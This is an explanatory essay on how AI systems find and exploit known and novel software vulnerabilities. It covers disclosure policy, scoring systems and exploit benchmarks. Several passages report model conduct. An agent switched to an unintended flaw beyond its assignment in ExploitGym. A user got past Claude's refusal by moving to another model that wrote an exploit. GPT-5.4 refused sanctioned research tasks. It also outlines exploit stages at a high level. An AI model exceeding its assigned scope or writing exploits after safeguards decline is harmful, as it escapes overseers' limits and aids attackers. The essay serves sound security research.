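# AI Discovery of Known and Novel Software Vulnerabilities, and How Much Concern Each Warrants

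## How software flaws are found, reported, rated and fixed

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone break its security, for instance by reading data they have no right to or by taking control of the machine the program runs on. People have searched for such flaws, to fix or exploit them, for about as long as computers have shared networks. AI systems built on large language models can now build attacks on flaws that are already public and find flaws that nobody had reported. These two abilities carry different risks, though press coverage often treats them as one. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of what ordinarily happens to a flaw from the time a programmer introduces it until the last user installs the fix.

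### From bug to exploit

A hypothetical photo viewer displays the caption stored in each picture file. Its programmer set aside memory for 200 characters but forgot to make the program check that the caption fits. This mistake in the code is a bug. Most bugs, such as one that shows the caption in the wrong typeface, don't affect security. The missing check is a vulnerability because a longer caption overwrites neighbouring memory that the program uses for other things, and whoever made the picture chooses what is written there.

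A researcher who suspects the flaw makes a picture with a caption of ten thousand letters, opens it and watches the viewer crash. That picture is a proof of concept, which shows that the flaw is real and that someone can trigger it. A crash alone is of little use to an attacker. An exploit would be a picture that took over the viewer and ran the attacker's program on the victim's computer. Turning a proof of concept into an exploit can be difficult, since current browsers and operating systems have defences that aim to keep a crash from becoming anything worse.

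In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) at the AI developer Anthropic accept a proof of concept only if it crashes the old version of a program but not the repaired version, which rules out crashes unrelated to the repaired flaw. They score exploits separately. Other organisations use the term more loosely. In a guide to its list of attacked flaws, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) describes a proof of concept as code that "would allow for exploitation", which is close to what Xiao and colleagues would call an exploit. A report that an AI system "produced a proof of concept" can therefore mean a crash or something much more serious.

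### Finding and confirming

The caption flaw might go unnoticed for years. Someone may find it by reading the code, but people more often find flaws of this kind with a fuzzer, a program that automates crash testing. A fuzzer starts with a few valid picture files, alters them more or less at random, feeds huge numbers of the altered files to the viewer and keeps the ones that crash it. Eventually, one of the altered files has an overlong caption. Better fuzzers also record which parts of the code each file reaches, and make more variants of any file that reaches a new part.

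Fuzzing works less well on flaws that cause no crash. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the company's programme for finding flaws in widely used software, gives an example from wolfSSL, a cryptography library on billions of devices. The flaw let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity and so create a convincing copy of a bank's site. Accepting a forged certificate would not normally make software crash, so a searcher needs some idea of what the code was supposed to do to notice the fault.

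An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with ordinary programming tools. When it searches code, it reads the source, picks out places where a check seems to be missing, writes an input that should trigger the fault, runs the program, and drops or refines its guess based on the result. Larger systems, like the one Anthropic describes, first map the whole codebase, then divide it among many copies of the model and sort their findings.

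Someone has to confirm a flaw, whether a person or an AI found it. In Anthropic's programme, its own staff or an outside security firm reproduces the fault, reassesses its severity and checks whether a fix already exists. A detailed report normally goes to the code's maintainers only after these checks. In open-source software, maintainers are often volunteers. Several have told the company that they are already overwhelmed by low-quality AI-written bug reports.

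### Private reporting and the 90-day limit

The researcher whose picture crashed the viewer now reports the flaw privately to its maintainers. In coordinated disclosure, the finder keeps the details secret for a fixed period and then publishes them. The secrecy protects users while the maintainers work on a fix. Without a deadline, some vendors would leave the flaw open indefinitely, and an attacker could find it independently in the meantime.

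Vendors usually have 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes the details. From 2021, Project Zero, a Google team that searches for flaws in widely used products, followed a variant that Willis (2025) calls "90+30". If a vendor produced a fix within 90 days, Project Zero gave users another 30 days to install it before publishing.

Whether 90 days is enough time to fix a flaw depends on how many other reports are waiting. Anthropic estimated that by 22 May 2026 it had reported 530 flaws of high or critical severity to open-source maintainers. The maintainers had fixed 75 of them, and 65 of those had a public advisory. Much of the backlog was due to timing, since it was still early in the 90-day window and fixing such a flaw took two weeks on average. But some maintainers had also asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed more time to design the fixes.

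Project Zero and Anthropic are both abandoning the 90-day limit, and both cite AI as the reason. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced on 13 November that Project Zero would publish 90 days after a report with no extra time for installation, then after 60 days from February 2027 and 30 days from January 2028. The team now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and no longer has time to negotiate with vendors over each one. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) set limits of 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for others, starting with reports made in January 2027. The limit for flaws under active attack remains seven days. Anthropic says the old norm was based on the assumptions that fixes moved at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same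 flaw while it was secret. The company says it sees such repeat findings more often as models improve, but it publishes no rate.

The two policies differ on whether severity should affect the deadline. Silvanovich argues that it shouldn't, because an attacker is as likely to find a minor flaw as a severe one, and severity changes only the harm that follows. Anthropic sets shorter deadlines for severe flaws. The potential harm matters as well as the chance of discovery, though, and maintainers with more reports than they can handle have to choose which flaws to fix first. Vendors made a related complaint to Project Zero, that an aggressive deadline can push a flaw that has one ahead of a worse flaw that has none. This is partly why Project Zero is shortening its deadline in steps.

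### Publication and the patch gap

Once the viewer's maintainers release a corrected version, or the deadline runs out, the flaw usually gets a public record in the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue. The non-profit MITRE launched the catalogue in 1999 with US government sponsorship, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Unveils Roadmap to Modernize CVE Program*, and more than 460 organisations can now assign numbers in it. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* explains that one of these organisations, often the software's vendor, first reserves a number. The record counts as published when it has a description and at least one public reference. Anthropic notes that maintainers fix some flaws without any public advisory, so a flaw's absence from the catalogue is weak evidence that nobody knew of it. This is one of several complications in deciding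 what counts as novel.

A zero-day, as Anthropic uses the term, is a flaw that the software's maintainers do not know about and so have had zero days to fix. An N-day is a flaw that is public, usually with a fix, but still open on machines whose owners have not updated. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks attacks, defines zero-days more narrowly, counting only flaws that someone maliciously exploited before a patch was public. A flaw that an AI agent finds and reports, and that is fixed with no attacker involved, is therefore a zero-day at discovery under Anthropic's definition but never under Google's. Counts of zero-days from the two kinds of source cannot be compared directly.

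Publishing a fix helps both defenders and attackers. The corrected photo viewer differs from the old one in a few lines, and anyone who compares the two can see that the new one checks the length of captions and infer what the flaw was. They can then attack any copy that has not been updated, even if they lacked the skill to find the flaw themselves. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and its installation on the affected machines.

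Much of that time passes before users can do anything. Willis describes an "upstream" gap, in which a maker of chip drivers may have a fix ready but the phone makers who use the drivers have yet to build it into an update. Firefox, which updates itself, is close to the best case, yet the fixes that Xiao and colleagues studied took a median of 19 days to get from Mozilla's public source code into a release. Microsoft's managed update service for Windows typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a fleet, and forces a restart only on day 11.

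These delays used to be tolerable because attackers were slow. The WannaCry worm of 2017 struck 59 days after Microsoft published the fix. A public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw in networking equipment, appeared after about two weeks, and of 25 flaws that the security firm Mandiant analysed in 2020, 16 took a month or more to exploit. Greig (2026), in *Google*, a news article for The Record, describes a recent flaw that was exploited faster. An AI research agent from the company Hacktron AI found it in BeyondTrust software (CVE-2026-1731), and Google saw one group of attackers using it within four days of publication and five more within seven. Google thinks attackers in general may now use language models to work from published patches, but the article has no evidence that these six groups did. One case also does not establish a trend, and nine of Mandiant's 25 flaws were also exploited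 in under a month. Silvanovich nevertheless thinks defenders should plan as though the interval between patch and attack were zero, a model she calls reasonable though imperfect.

### Severity, likelihood and known attacks

No organisation can repair everything at once, so security teams rank flaws. They use three public measures, which people often confuse.

| Measure | What it describes | Form | Exists for an unpublished flaw? |
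|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) | How severe the flaw is | Score from 0 to 10 | Yes, anyone can work one out |
| EPSS (Exploit Prediction Scoring System) | How likely an attempt to exploit it is in the next 30 days | Probability from 0 to 1 | No |
| CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities list | Whether attackers have already used it or tried to | On the list or off it | No |

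A CVSS score starts from the nature of the flaw, including whether an attacker can reach it over a network, whether the victim has to do something first, and how much damage follows. The photo viewer's flaw scores somewhat lower because the victim must open a picture. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the specification from the non-profit that manages the system, explains that the basic score uses worst-case assumptions about everything else, including how active attackers are and how exposed the machine is, until the user fills in those details. Many users never fill them in. A flaw can therefore score 9.8 even if it is in a program that nobody exposes to the internet. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US standards institute whose national database adds such scores to CVE records, warns that "CVSS is not a measure of risk."

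EPSS is a machine-learning model that estimates how likely attackers anywhere in the world are to try to exploit a given flaw. It uses information about each catalogued flaw and records of real attacks, and updates its estimates as new information arrives. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) reports that the version it describes was 82% better than earlier ones at distinguishing exploited flaws from the rest. EPSS does not account for the harm a successful attack would do to a particular hospital or bank, so FIRST's *What is EPSS?* cautions against using it as a risk score on its own.

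CISA lists a flaw only if it has a CVE number, reliable evidence of an attack and a clear remedy, such as an update. A failed attack counts as evidence, even one against a decoy machine that researchers set up to attract attackers, but scanning for the flaw or publishing a proof of concept does not. 0dayNews' *CISA KEV remediation deadlines* counted 1,814 flaws on the list on 5 December 2026, a small fraction of all CVE entries. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites the security firm VulnCheck's count of 100,222 CVE entries in 2026 by 13 November, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025 in another tracker's figures. VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to searching with AI, and finds that the share of flaws attackers exploit has held at about 1.4%. Greig reports a lower figure from Google, which counted 141 exploited flaws among those disclosed from January to August, or two or three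 in a thousand. The two firms presumably see different attacks and accept different evidence, but both find that attackers exploit only a small minority of published flaws.

US government practice has changed in line with these numbers. In June 2026 CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to rank their repairs by whether the machine is exposed, whether the flaw is on the exploited list, whether an attacker could automate the exploit, and how much control a successful attack would give. Agencies must now fix the most urgent flaws within three days, as HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive Improving How Federal Agencies Prioritize the Reduction* reports, while lower-risk ones can wait.

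Most of these tools are unavailable for a flaw that an AI system has only just found. EPSS covers catalogued flaws, and CISA's list includes only flaws that have a CVE number and have been used in an attack. That leaves an estimate of severity, usually from the finder, who may have reasons to rate it high.

The headline "AI finds vulnerability" can therefore describe events of very different seriousness. A model might receive a published CVE entry and reproduce a crash that the maintainers fixed a year ago. An agent might find an unreported flaw in an obscure library, which the maintainers then fix within two weeks. The headline also fits the BeyondTrust flaw, and it would fit an agent that found an unknown vulnerability in a current browser and wrote a working exploit before the browser's developers knew about the flaw. How much concern does each case warrant, and what does a reader need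 to know about the flaw, the model and its users to tell them apart?

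## What makes a flaw known or novel

On 19 August 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz used AI models to find a serious flaw in PHP, the programming language behind WordPress and Drupal websites. Within two days they confirmed that an outsider could use it to take control of both kinds of site. They reported it on 24 August to PHP's security team, which acknowledged the report on 21 September. The fix and the details were published together on 21 October, according to the finders' timeline, which Willison (2026) reproduces.

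A flaw is always known or unknown to particular people, and much of the confusion about AI and new vulnerabilities comes from not saying which people. On 1 September, Wiz knew about this flaw. PHP's maintainers had a report of it that they had not yet acknowledged and may not have read. The public did not know about it. An attacker might also have found it, but the timeline doesn't show whether one had.

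### Known to whom

Under Anthropic's definition, a flaw is a zero-day only while the software's maintainers don't know about it, so the PHP flaw stopped being one on 24 August. But no fix was available for another eight weeks, so owners of PHP sites were no safer the day after the report than the day before. *Zero Day Attacks* (Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju, 2026) reports a looser definition from NIST, which covers any weakness that is undiscovered or unpatched. Under Anthropic's stricter definition, a flaw that has been reported but not fixed is neither a zero-day nor an N-day, and is better described as "unpublished".

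Public knowledge is easier to check, but the CVE catalogue lags behind it. Willison reports that Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, used to get a CVE number in two or three days and now waits three or four weeks. Craig-Wood therefore releases fixes with the number marked as pending, so anyone can read a fix weeks before the flaw appears in the catalogue.

Attackers' knowledge of a flaw usually stays hidden until someone catches them. Jibunoh and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that zero-days went undetected for 312 days on average before disclosure, but that average cannot include those never detected. Someone who finds a flaw can show that it had no public record, but not that nobody else knew about it.

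When a language model appears to discover a flaw, it may be recalling an advisory or the corrected code from its training data.

### What the searcher has to go on

Researchers who test AI agents can keep a flaw fixed and change only how much the agent is told about it. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) does this with 1,507 old flaws from 188 open-source projects. At the lowest level, an agent gets only the code from before the fix. The next level adds a short description of the flaw, with its type, cause and rough location. Higher levels add a record of where the program crashed, and then the fix itself.

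*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 flaws whose finders earned rewards, and varies how much information the agent gets, with finer steps at the low end. The agent gets no information, the general class of weakness, the class plus the title of the original report, or the whole report. In *ExploitGym* (2026), the agent starts with much more information, because it is given an input that already triggers the flaw.

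| What the searcher has | Work that remains | Where this happens outside a test |
|---|---|---|
| Only the program | Find a flaw, trigger it, exploit it | A search for unreported flaws |
| The class of weakness | Find the faulty code, trigger the flaw, exploit it | A rumour |
| A written description | Pin down the faulty code, trigger the flaw, exploit it | A published advisory |
| The fix | Work out what it corrects, trigger the flaw, exploit it | The patch gap |
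| An input that triggers the flaw | Exploit it | A published proof of concept |

The rows aren't strictly ordered from hard to easy. Xiao and colleagues gave models the fixes for Firefox flaws without the advisory text. For Windows flaws, they gave models the advisory and both versions of the program, but no source code. The flaw probably determines which set of information helps more.

Papers differ on which level is realistic. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks (2026)* uses only the written description, on the grounds that the higher levels leak parts of the solution. Wang and colleagues consider it realistic to supply the fix, since attackers study fixes during the patch gap. The first approach fits a developer checking a bug report before a fix exists, while the second fits an attacker studying last week's update, which contains the fix.

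Even an agent given only the program has some help, because the test's designers picked a program they knew was flawed. A searcher outside a test can spend weeks on code without knowing whether it contains a flaw.

### The rumour of August 2026

Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, argues in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (2026) that an AI agent now needs very little help to find a flaw. The example is a flaw in cohttp, an OCaml library for web software, that let visitors read files a website's owner never meant to publish. Someone using Anthropic's Claude Fable had found it and reported it privately.

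Before studying the proposed fix in detail, Madhavapeddy asked an AI agent to look for that general kind of mistake in the affected code. Claude Fable's safeguards blocked the request. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, did not block it and found several related problems. The agent also produced a working exploit against a local test server in under a minute.

Madhavapeddy then posted the fix publicly for other developers to review. Within about ten minutes, Madhavapeddy's own website was receiving probes for the same kind of flaw. The official record, OCaml's *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026), dates the report to 11 August, the public fix to 14 August and the corrected release to 20 August.

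In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) concludes that "a mere rumor" of an exploit is enough for an agent to find it. The cohttp case is weaker evidence for this than it sounds. If the strangers who sent the probes were reacting to cohttp at all, they could see the fix, which is much more than a rumour. Automated scanners also try this common kind of attack on web servers all the time, so the ten minutes are suggestive but not conclusive.

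The evidence about rumours comes from Madhavapeddy's own agent, which had a lot of information: the right library, the affected code and the type of mistake. CyberGym's written descriptions contain about as much. Someone who had heard only that an OCaml web library had a security problem would have had to search more, although a small library doesn't take long to search.

Zhang and colleagues tested something closer to a real rumour by telling eight agents, using models from 2025, only the class of weakness. The agents found flaws worth $18,705 in rewards between them, compared with $9,700 without any hint. Even this short hint seems to have helped, although the $9,700 total rests on only 13 successes in 320 pairings of agent and flaw, so one or two large rewards could shift it a lot.

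Zhang and colleagues also note that the standard list has fewer than 1,000 classes of weakness. A searcher with enough money could try every class without a rumour. With a rumour, the searcher learns that this particular program has a flaw to find, and saves the cost of trying the other classes.

*Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026), by a former head of security for the programming language Go, argues that secrecy protects users much less than it once did because attackers no longer need to see a confidential report and can use their own models to find the flaw. This is an experienced maintainer's judgement rather than a measurement, and its strength depends on how often separate searchers find the same flaw.

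### Cases that blur the line

The cohttp fix was public for six days before a release included it, and the Firefox fixes that Xiao and colleagues studied were typically public for longer. During that time, the maintainers and anyone who reads the project's source code know of the flaw, but ordinary users have no update to install. Xiao and colleagues call these flaws N-days. That label is right for judging what a model did, since the model worked from the fix, but users are exposed much as they would be to a zero-day.

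Sometimes a project fixes a flaw in its main code but leaves it in a released version that people use. Bressers (2026) discusses these "backport gaps" with the researcher Roi Nisimi in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*. Bressers thinks that finding them used to be very hard and is now very easy.

Other fixes reach users but don't work. When Wang and colleagues asked agents to reproduce old flaws, some of the resulting inputs also crashed the corrected programs. They traced these crashes to 17 incomplete fixes (the paper's abstract counts 18) and 10 previously unreported flaws. An incomplete fix leaves a publicly described flaw open while everyone, including the maintainers, believes it is closed, which makes it as dangerous as a zero-day. But an agent that finds such a flaw using the public description has done less than one that finds a flaw without a description.

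A published flaw can also recur in another program. Julia's *Path traversal in the HTTP.jl static file server via separator/absolute path segments* (2026) describes a mistake much like the one in cohttp, in a web library that other people wrote in another language. The programmers made similar mistakes separately, so these are two flaws, whereas copied code would have made them a single flaw in two places. Neither library's maintainers could have learned of their own flaw from the other's record.

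Most zero-days result from familiar kinds of mistakes. Jibunoh and colleagues examined 42 recent incidents and two larger databases that together cover about 20 years. The most common cause was memory corruption, the kind of error in the hypothetical photo viewer. If "novel" required a new kind of mistake, very few flaws would be novel.

A flaw published after a model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends, is public but should be new to the model. Xiao and colleagues chose their 21 Windows flaws this way and gave the agents no internet access, so the models had to work from the patches rather than from memory. This safeguard is imperfect because a fix can be in public source code for weeks before the advisory appears, and the training data may include it. The effect of such contamination may be small, since Wang and colleagues checked CyberGym using 139 more recent flaws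 and found no strong sign that it had affected the scores.

The most misleading case is a known flaw labelled a "zero-day" because the model isn't given its description. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann et al., 2025) uses 40 catalogued flaws in web applications, all published in May and June 2024. In its "zero-day" setting, an agent gets the application but no description of the flaw. *CyberEvolver* (2026) still uses that label for CVE-Bench, about two years after the flaws became public. Newer models' training data may include them.

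Schneier had commented on this usage in 2024, when an earlier paper by some of the same researchers reported that teams of agents could exploit zero-days. In *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities*, Schneier (2024) wrote, "The LLMs aren't finding new vulnerabilities," and explained that "zero-days" here meant flaws the models had not trained on. This was more a clarification than a complaint, but readers did complain, and one insisted that a zero-day is a flaw the vendor and the wider public don't know about. Another answered that the researchers had defined their term and were free to use it.

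A similar shift has occurred in research on detecting attacks. Jibunoh and colleagues found that many systems described as catching zero-day attacks in fact catch behaviour unlike anything in their training data. In both fields, "zero-day" has come to mean unknown to the model rather than unknown to the maintainers. People who read only a paper's headline won't see how it defines the term, so "withheld flaw" would mislead fewer of them. The tests are still useful, because an agent has to search for the withheld flaw and the researchers can check its answer.

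### A weakness in mathematics

All these cases involve a program whose maintainers can correct it. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports a different kind of case. On 2 December 2026 the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

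Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government and have restricted access to the findings. They have not named the affected algorithms or disclosed their methods. They say the newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, don't share the weaknesses.

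According to the companies, the weaknesses are in "the underlying mathematics" and "have always existed". Even a perfect implementation of the affected cryptography would have them, so the remedy is to replace the cryptography wherever it is in use. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to do this for their own systems by the first half of 2027, having previously expected it to take several years. Many organisations will presumably take longer, which would make the patch gap unusually long if the details became public.

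It is also unclear whether the weaknesses were new to everyone. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) asks whether the NSA, which employs many mathematicians, had already found them, but concedes that only people with access to classified information would know. Soghoian also cites a Reuters report that the NSA has shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and wants a "first look" at the results of any that continues.

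Outsiders, meanwhile, have been working from something like a rumour. Soghoian describes how Valsorda used the NSA's published guidance to infer which widely used algorithms might be affected, and says Schneier heard a similar account from a source. Neither the companies nor the government has confirmed these accounts. Such a hint may help much less with a mathematical problem than with a few files of code. But two companies reached such results separately, so a third might do so too.

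### Novelty, difficulty and severity

A flaw can be new without being serious. In January 2026 the maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, published 12 flaws on one day, all of them new. *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days (2026)*, a post from the company AISLE, singles out one of them as a very rare high-severity flaw.

A discovery can be new, difficult and harmless for now. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, and found a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Anthropic calls these substantial research advances, but they affect no system in production.

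Old flaws can be devastating, as the one WannaCry exploited was. "Old" is ambiguous, because a flaw may sit in the code for years before anyone reports it. *New OpenSSH Vulnerability* (Schneier, 2026) describes one that had been in the code for a decade. It let attackers log in to certain Linux accounts whose owners had turned off password login, and exploiting it took almost no skill.

Known flaws are not always easy to exploit. Zhu and colleagues needed 5 to 24 hours of human work to set up and reproduce each flaw in CVE-Bench, even with the flaw's public record as a guide.

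Estimates of exploitability depend on who the attacker is. Xiao and colleagues' test included 14 Windows flaws that Microsoft had rated less likely or unlikely to be exploited. A model produced crashes for 13 of them and a full exploit for one rated "unlikely". Xiao and colleagues think those ratings assume human attackers.

### A working definition

A flaw is known if a public record of it exists when the search begins, whether as a catalogue entry, an advisory or a fix in public source code. It remains known even if a tester withholds that record from the model. A flaw is unpublished if the maintainers have received a report but there is no public record. It is novel if there is no public record and nobody has told the maintainers, even if an attacker already knows of it. An unreported flaw in independently written code is therefore novel even if it repeats a known mistake. A flaw that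 remains after an incomplete fix is also novel if nobody has reported that the fix failed, because the public record wrongly lists it as fixed.

How much an agent has achieved depends on the information it was given as well as on whether the flaw was already known. Madhavapeddy's agent found an unpublished flaw with the help of a strong hint. That is a greater achievement than reproducing a catalogued flaw from its description, but a smaller one than finding a novel flaw in a program that nobody had pointed to.

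## Tests in which the model is told of the flaw

Most published tests of what AI models can do with software flaws start from a known flaw. Researchers therefore know what a correct answer looks like and can score hundreds of attempts automatically. The tests also put the model in a position similar to that of an attacker during the patch gap.

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang et al., 2024) reports a test of a GPT-4 agent on 15 one-day flaws ("one-day" is another name for an N-day). The agent exploited 13 of them (87%) when given their public descriptions, and one (7%) without them. The sample is small, but a fall from 13 to 1 is unlikely to be due to chance. Finding the flaws was this agent's main obstacle, and the descriptions removed most of that obstacle.

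The 87% did not carry over to other sets of flaws. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gives 13% as the best reported result on CVE-Bench, the set of 40 web flaws. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 agents on three flaws, then the best three on 80. The agents coped with simple flaws in code libraries but consistently failed when the vulnerable program needed several services running together. Their attack code often ran without effect because the software wasn't configured properly or the agent couldn't log in. When Liu and colleagues left out part of the login information, performance fell by more than a third.

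CyberGym, which tests agents on 1,507 old flaws, produced similar results in 2025. In its main setting, an agent gets the unrepaired code, typically nearly 400,000 lines, and a description of the flaw, typically about 24 words. It succeeds if it writes an input that triggers the flaw in the old version but not in the repaired one. In an early version of the paper, Wang and colleagues reported a best score of 11.9%, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The nine models they tested reached 18.6% between them, because different models succeeded on different flaws.

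The early version also states that the agents found 15 unreported flaws while trying to reproduce old ones, compared with 10 in the later version.

CyberGym is now too easy to separate the best models. Anthropic still included it in the system card (a developer's report of its tests of a model) for Claude Sonnet 5, but by September 2026 had dropped it from the card for Claude Mythos 5.1 because scores had saturated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes the confusion that saturated tests caused in spring 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview both scored near the maximum on many of these tests, which hid a large difference in their ability to write exploits.

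### From crash to exploit

A crash counts as success on CyberGym, but an exploit takes much more. To take over the hypothetical photo viewer, an attacker has to make the overlong caption put particular values in particular places in memory. The attacker doesn't know where those places are, because current operating systems randomize memory addresses each time a program starts. In a browser, the attacker also has to escape from a sandbox, a walled-off area that stops a fault in one component from spreading to the rest.

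Lee and Brumley built ExploitBench to measure how far along this path a model gets. It uses 41 published flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and Edge. V8 is a hardened target, and Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for any of these flaws. The agent gets a short description of the flaw, the source code and the fix, and attacks an ordinary release build with all its defences on. It has 300 turns, each with one round of reasoning and one tool call.

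The benchmark divides exploitation into 16 capabilities in five tiers. A program checks each capability, using values that change from run to run so that an agent can't pass by repeating an answer it saw earlier. The table gives the number of flaws on which a model reached each tier in at least one of three runs, with the top tier split into its two parts.

| Stage reached, out of 41 flaws | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
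|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Gained some control of memory inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Got past the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Redirected the program | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Ran the attacker's own code | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Judged by the second row alone, GPT-5.5 is about three-quarters as capable as Mythos Preview. It has no successes in the last row, although it did run its own code for one flaw when Lee and Brumley used OpenAI's coding tool instead of their own set-up. None of the other seven publicly available models ran its own code for any flaw. Lack of time doesn't seem to explain the failures, since runs stalled with very different numbers of turns left.

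*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of the same test, reports that Mythos Preview exploited 21 flaws rather than 18. This count includes flaws the model exploited only in a variant where the software prompts it to keep going or to wrap up. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, and the benchmark's creators checked the results.

A Mythos Preview run cost about $204 on average. With three runs per flaw, the total was roughly $1,400 for each flaw the model exploited, including failed runs.

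A model's failure to crash a program is also not good evidence that a flaw is harmless. Some V8 flaws make the engine produce wrong machine code without causing a fault that a crash detector would catch. Agents rarely got a crash from these flaws, yet Mythos Preview fully exploited three of them.

The gap between identifying flaws and exploiting them has persisted in newer models. Anthropic reports that, in its tests, Claude Opus 5 had improved at identifying flaws but remained substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them.

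### Intended and unintended routes

*ExploitGym* covers a wider range of software. Of its 898 flaws, 520 are in ordinary open-source programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent gets the input that triggers the flaw, a description of it and the source code, but normally not the fix. It has two hours to write an exploit.

Each target machine holds a secret that the agent can read only by running code with privileges it shouldn't have. Reading the secret proves that the agent broke in, but not that it used the intended flaw. A separate AI judge therefore reads the record of each run, and the paper counts a run as a success only if the agent exploited that flaw. In a check on 58 runs, one judge agreed with human experts on all of them and another on 56.

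| Model | Secret read by any route | Intended flaw exploited | Intended flaw exploited with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |

Mythos Preview took an unintended route 69 times and GPT-5.5 took one 90 times. Usually, while studying the flaw it had been given, the agent noticed a more useful one nearby and switched to it. In a few runs, the agent decided that the given flaw was a dead end and searched the program for another. This is some evidence that the agents can find flaws without help, but the totals are not counts of novel flaws. The targets are old versions of programs, so an agent may have found, or remembered, a flaw that the maintainers fixed long ago.

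The larger numbers come from tests with standard defences switched off, including random memory addresses and the V8 sandbox. When the researchers repeated the successful tasks with those defences on, most of the exploits failed, but Mythos Preview kept 45 of its 157 successes. GPT-5.5 kept fewer overall but did better in the Linux kernel, where it exploited eight flaws to Mythos Preview's three.

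Mythos Preview exploited 18 of 41 V8 flaws with defences on in ExploitBench, but only 17 of 185 in ExploitGym. Several differences between the tests probably contribute to this gap. ExploitBench supplies the fix, allows three attempts and has no time limit. Its flaws also come from a list of V8 flaws of interest to exploit writers, while many of ExploitGym's come from automated crash testing. Some of ExploitGym's flaws may be impossible to exploit, but nobody knows how many because the researchers don't have a working exploit for every flaw. A score of 157 out of 898 therefore doesn't show what share of the possible exploits the model missed.

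The scores can also understate a model's ability. Mythos Preview ran out of time on about a quarter of the tasks. In a longer test, it was still finding new exploits after two hours and had not clearly levelled off by six hours. Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing after the first half hour. Opus 4.7, with seven successes, scored lower than the older Opus 4.6, partly because it often decided early that a flaw could not be exploited and stopped. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds.

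All these results come from research access with the developers' filters off. When the researchers turned OpenAI's ordinary filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters blocked every exploit attempt.

### From patch to exploit in Firefox and Windows

In both benchmarks the agent gets a description of the flaw, but an attacker who watches a project's source code may have only the patch. Xiao and colleagues tested that situation in June 2026 with 18 security patches for the JavaScript engine in Firefox. Each agent received the changed lines, the name of the component, Mozilla's severity rating and copies of the engine from before and after the patch. The researchers removed the test Mozilla's developers had written to check the patch, because that test would have shown how to trigger the flaw.

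Mythos Preview produced a proof of concept for 14 of the 18 flaws. It finished the first in about 12 minutes and 13 of them within 40 minutes. Opus 4.8 produced 11, and Opus 4.5, the oldest of the six models, produced 2. Mythos Preview was also much more consistent. In a separate experiment with 50 attempts per flaw, it succeeded every time on seven flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so on only one.

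The researchers next gave each model its own crashes and asked it to write exploits. An exploit counted only if it read a secret file that JavaScript should not be able to reach, and if it worked in the old engine but not in the repaired one. Mythos Preview wrote eight, the first in just under an hour and the last after about 12 hours. Opus 4.8 wrote two, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 wrote one each. The times are based on the best of three attempts at each flaw and are calculated as if all the flaws were worked on at once, so an attacker running one attempt after another would need much longer.

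The second part of the study used the 21 Windows flaws, all in the kernel. In place of source code, the agents had output from standard tools that reconstruct readable code from the compiled program and compare the versions before and after the patch. Each agent started as an ordinary user on a live Windows machine and tried to gain full control of it.

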